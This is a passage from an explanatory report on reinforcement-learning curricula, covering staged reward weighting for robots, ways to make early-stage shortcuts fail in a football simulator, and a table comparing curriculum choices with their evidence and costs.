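A curriculum can also leave the task alone and change what the agent earns for it. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, studied robots that should complete a task and also move smoothly or save energy. If penalties for jerky movement apply from the start, the robot may learn to stay still. The total reward is

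(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward,

and in the first stage *w* is zero, so only the task counts.

The second stage begins when the task reward levels off. The program fits a line to the recent rewards, giving little weight to outliers, and waits until the line is almost flat. The reward must also be at least 1.5 times a random policy's reward, which guards against mistaking the flat start of training for a plateau. After the switch, *w* rises linearly to its final value over 200,000 steps. The replay buffer stores the two rewards separately, so the agent can reuse old experience with the new weighting.

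With a final *w* of 0.25, the curriculum raised average success on four robot-arm tasks from 62.1% to 97.6%. For a wheeled robot that has to avoid obstacles, it raised success from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three weightings. At a final *w* of 0.75, success on the arm tasks was close to zero with or without the curriculum, because the final reward made the task hardly worth doing even for an agent that had already learned it.

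Freitag and colleagues also varied the length of the first stage, which few studies do. On five tasks, they switched after 250,000, 500,000 or one million steps. The earliest switch did worst, though it still beat training on the full reward from the start. The other two gave similar results. If jerky movements learned in the first stage had crowded out smooth ones, the latest switch should have done worse. Raising *w* gradually instead of at once also made little difference. In a small test on two tasks, agents that restarted with new weights at the switch ended up performing about as well as agents that kept their old ones.

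This is useful evidence against crowding out, but the setting made crowding out less likely. The agents used SAC, which rewards exploration and keeps a replay buffer, and the skill from the first stage remained part of the target task. CURO's hunting agents, which first trained without a penalty for failed catches, benefited similarly. But staged rewards don't always help. Freitag and colleagues cite work on autonomous trucks in which a three-stage version was largely ineffective.

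### Making the shortcut fail early

All of these methods leave in place an early stage that rewards the wrong strategy and are meant to limit the consequences. A developer can also change the stage so that the shortcut doesn't work there either.

One way to discourage early shortcuts is to keep the target stage's rules in the earlier stages. If the short practice games at Electronic Arts continued after the first goal, a team that rushes and defends badly would concede often enough to lose its advantage. The opponents could still be slow, and the ball could still start near their goal. The games would take longer, so the team would play fewer of them.

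Another option is to add a defender who makes the shortcut less effective. Suppose an extra defender in stage one cuts the chance of scoring from a rush from 0.90 to 0.30 and leaves passing at 0.50. An untrained agent still scores on 40% of its attacks, so it has enough successes to learn from, and it now learns to pass. The developer would have to lower the promotion threshold, because no policy can score on more than 50% of its attacks. The defender's behaviour should also vary, or the agent may learn a trick that beats only that defender.

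The developer can also choose starting positions that need the missing skill. The football simulator already has some, such as those in "Pass and Shoot with Keeper", where the player with the ball has a defender alongside and an unmarked teammate in front of goal. "Run to Score", where a player with the ball runs at an empty goal while five opponents chase from behind, gives practice in rushing instead. After 50 million steps of training on each scenario separately, the simulator's baseline agents averaged 0.66 in the passing scenario and 0.88 in the running one, so the passing scenario is harder but still learnable. The starts should come early enough to include the moves that lead up to the pass, since the agents that practised only at an unlocked door often failed to reach that point.

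The evidence for redesigning early stages is indirect and comes mainly from CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels made agents much less likely to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. None of the football studies compares two curricula that differ only in whether a rush works in the first stage.

### The choices compared

| Choice | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
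|---|---|---|---|
| Promote by score in the next stage | Moving up too early or too late | Calculation only | Extra test games |
| Lower thresholds in early stages | Long practice of a shortcut | Used at Electronic Arts, not tested separately | Weaker basic skills at promotion |
| Maximum stage length | Agents stuck in an early stage | Used by Küble and colleagues, not tested separately | Slow learners move up unprepared |
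| Difficulty that can ease after a drop | Moving up too early | 75.8% against 62.0% for a fixed schedule in small-sided football (Bassich and colleagues) | Needs an adjustable difficulty scale |
| Spacing by measured difficulty | Sudden return of sparse reward | Broad distortions cut scoring from 75.8% to 67.0% in the same game | Tests at many settings |
| More exploration after promotion | Too few attempts at the alternative | No run isolates it | More random play for a while |
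| Hard tasks mixed in early | Habits formed on easy tasks | Beat strict order for Zaremba and Sutskever, but with correct answers supplied | Wasted attempts if the agent never succeeds |
| Easy tasks kept later | Forgetting | Helped language models mainly on easier problems | Slower recovery from a shortcut |
| Automatic choice of tasks | Time spent on mastered or impossible tasks | PATH solved 11% of terrains, the next best method 4% (Liu and Chen) | Needs a task graph, and can miss shortcuts |
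| Rewards added in stages | Penalties that discourage exploration | Success rose from 62.1% to 97.6% on robot-arm tasks (Freitag and colleagues) | Fails if the final penalties are too large |
| Early stage where the shortcut fails | The shortcut itself | Indirect, from CoinRun | Fewer early successes, more design work |
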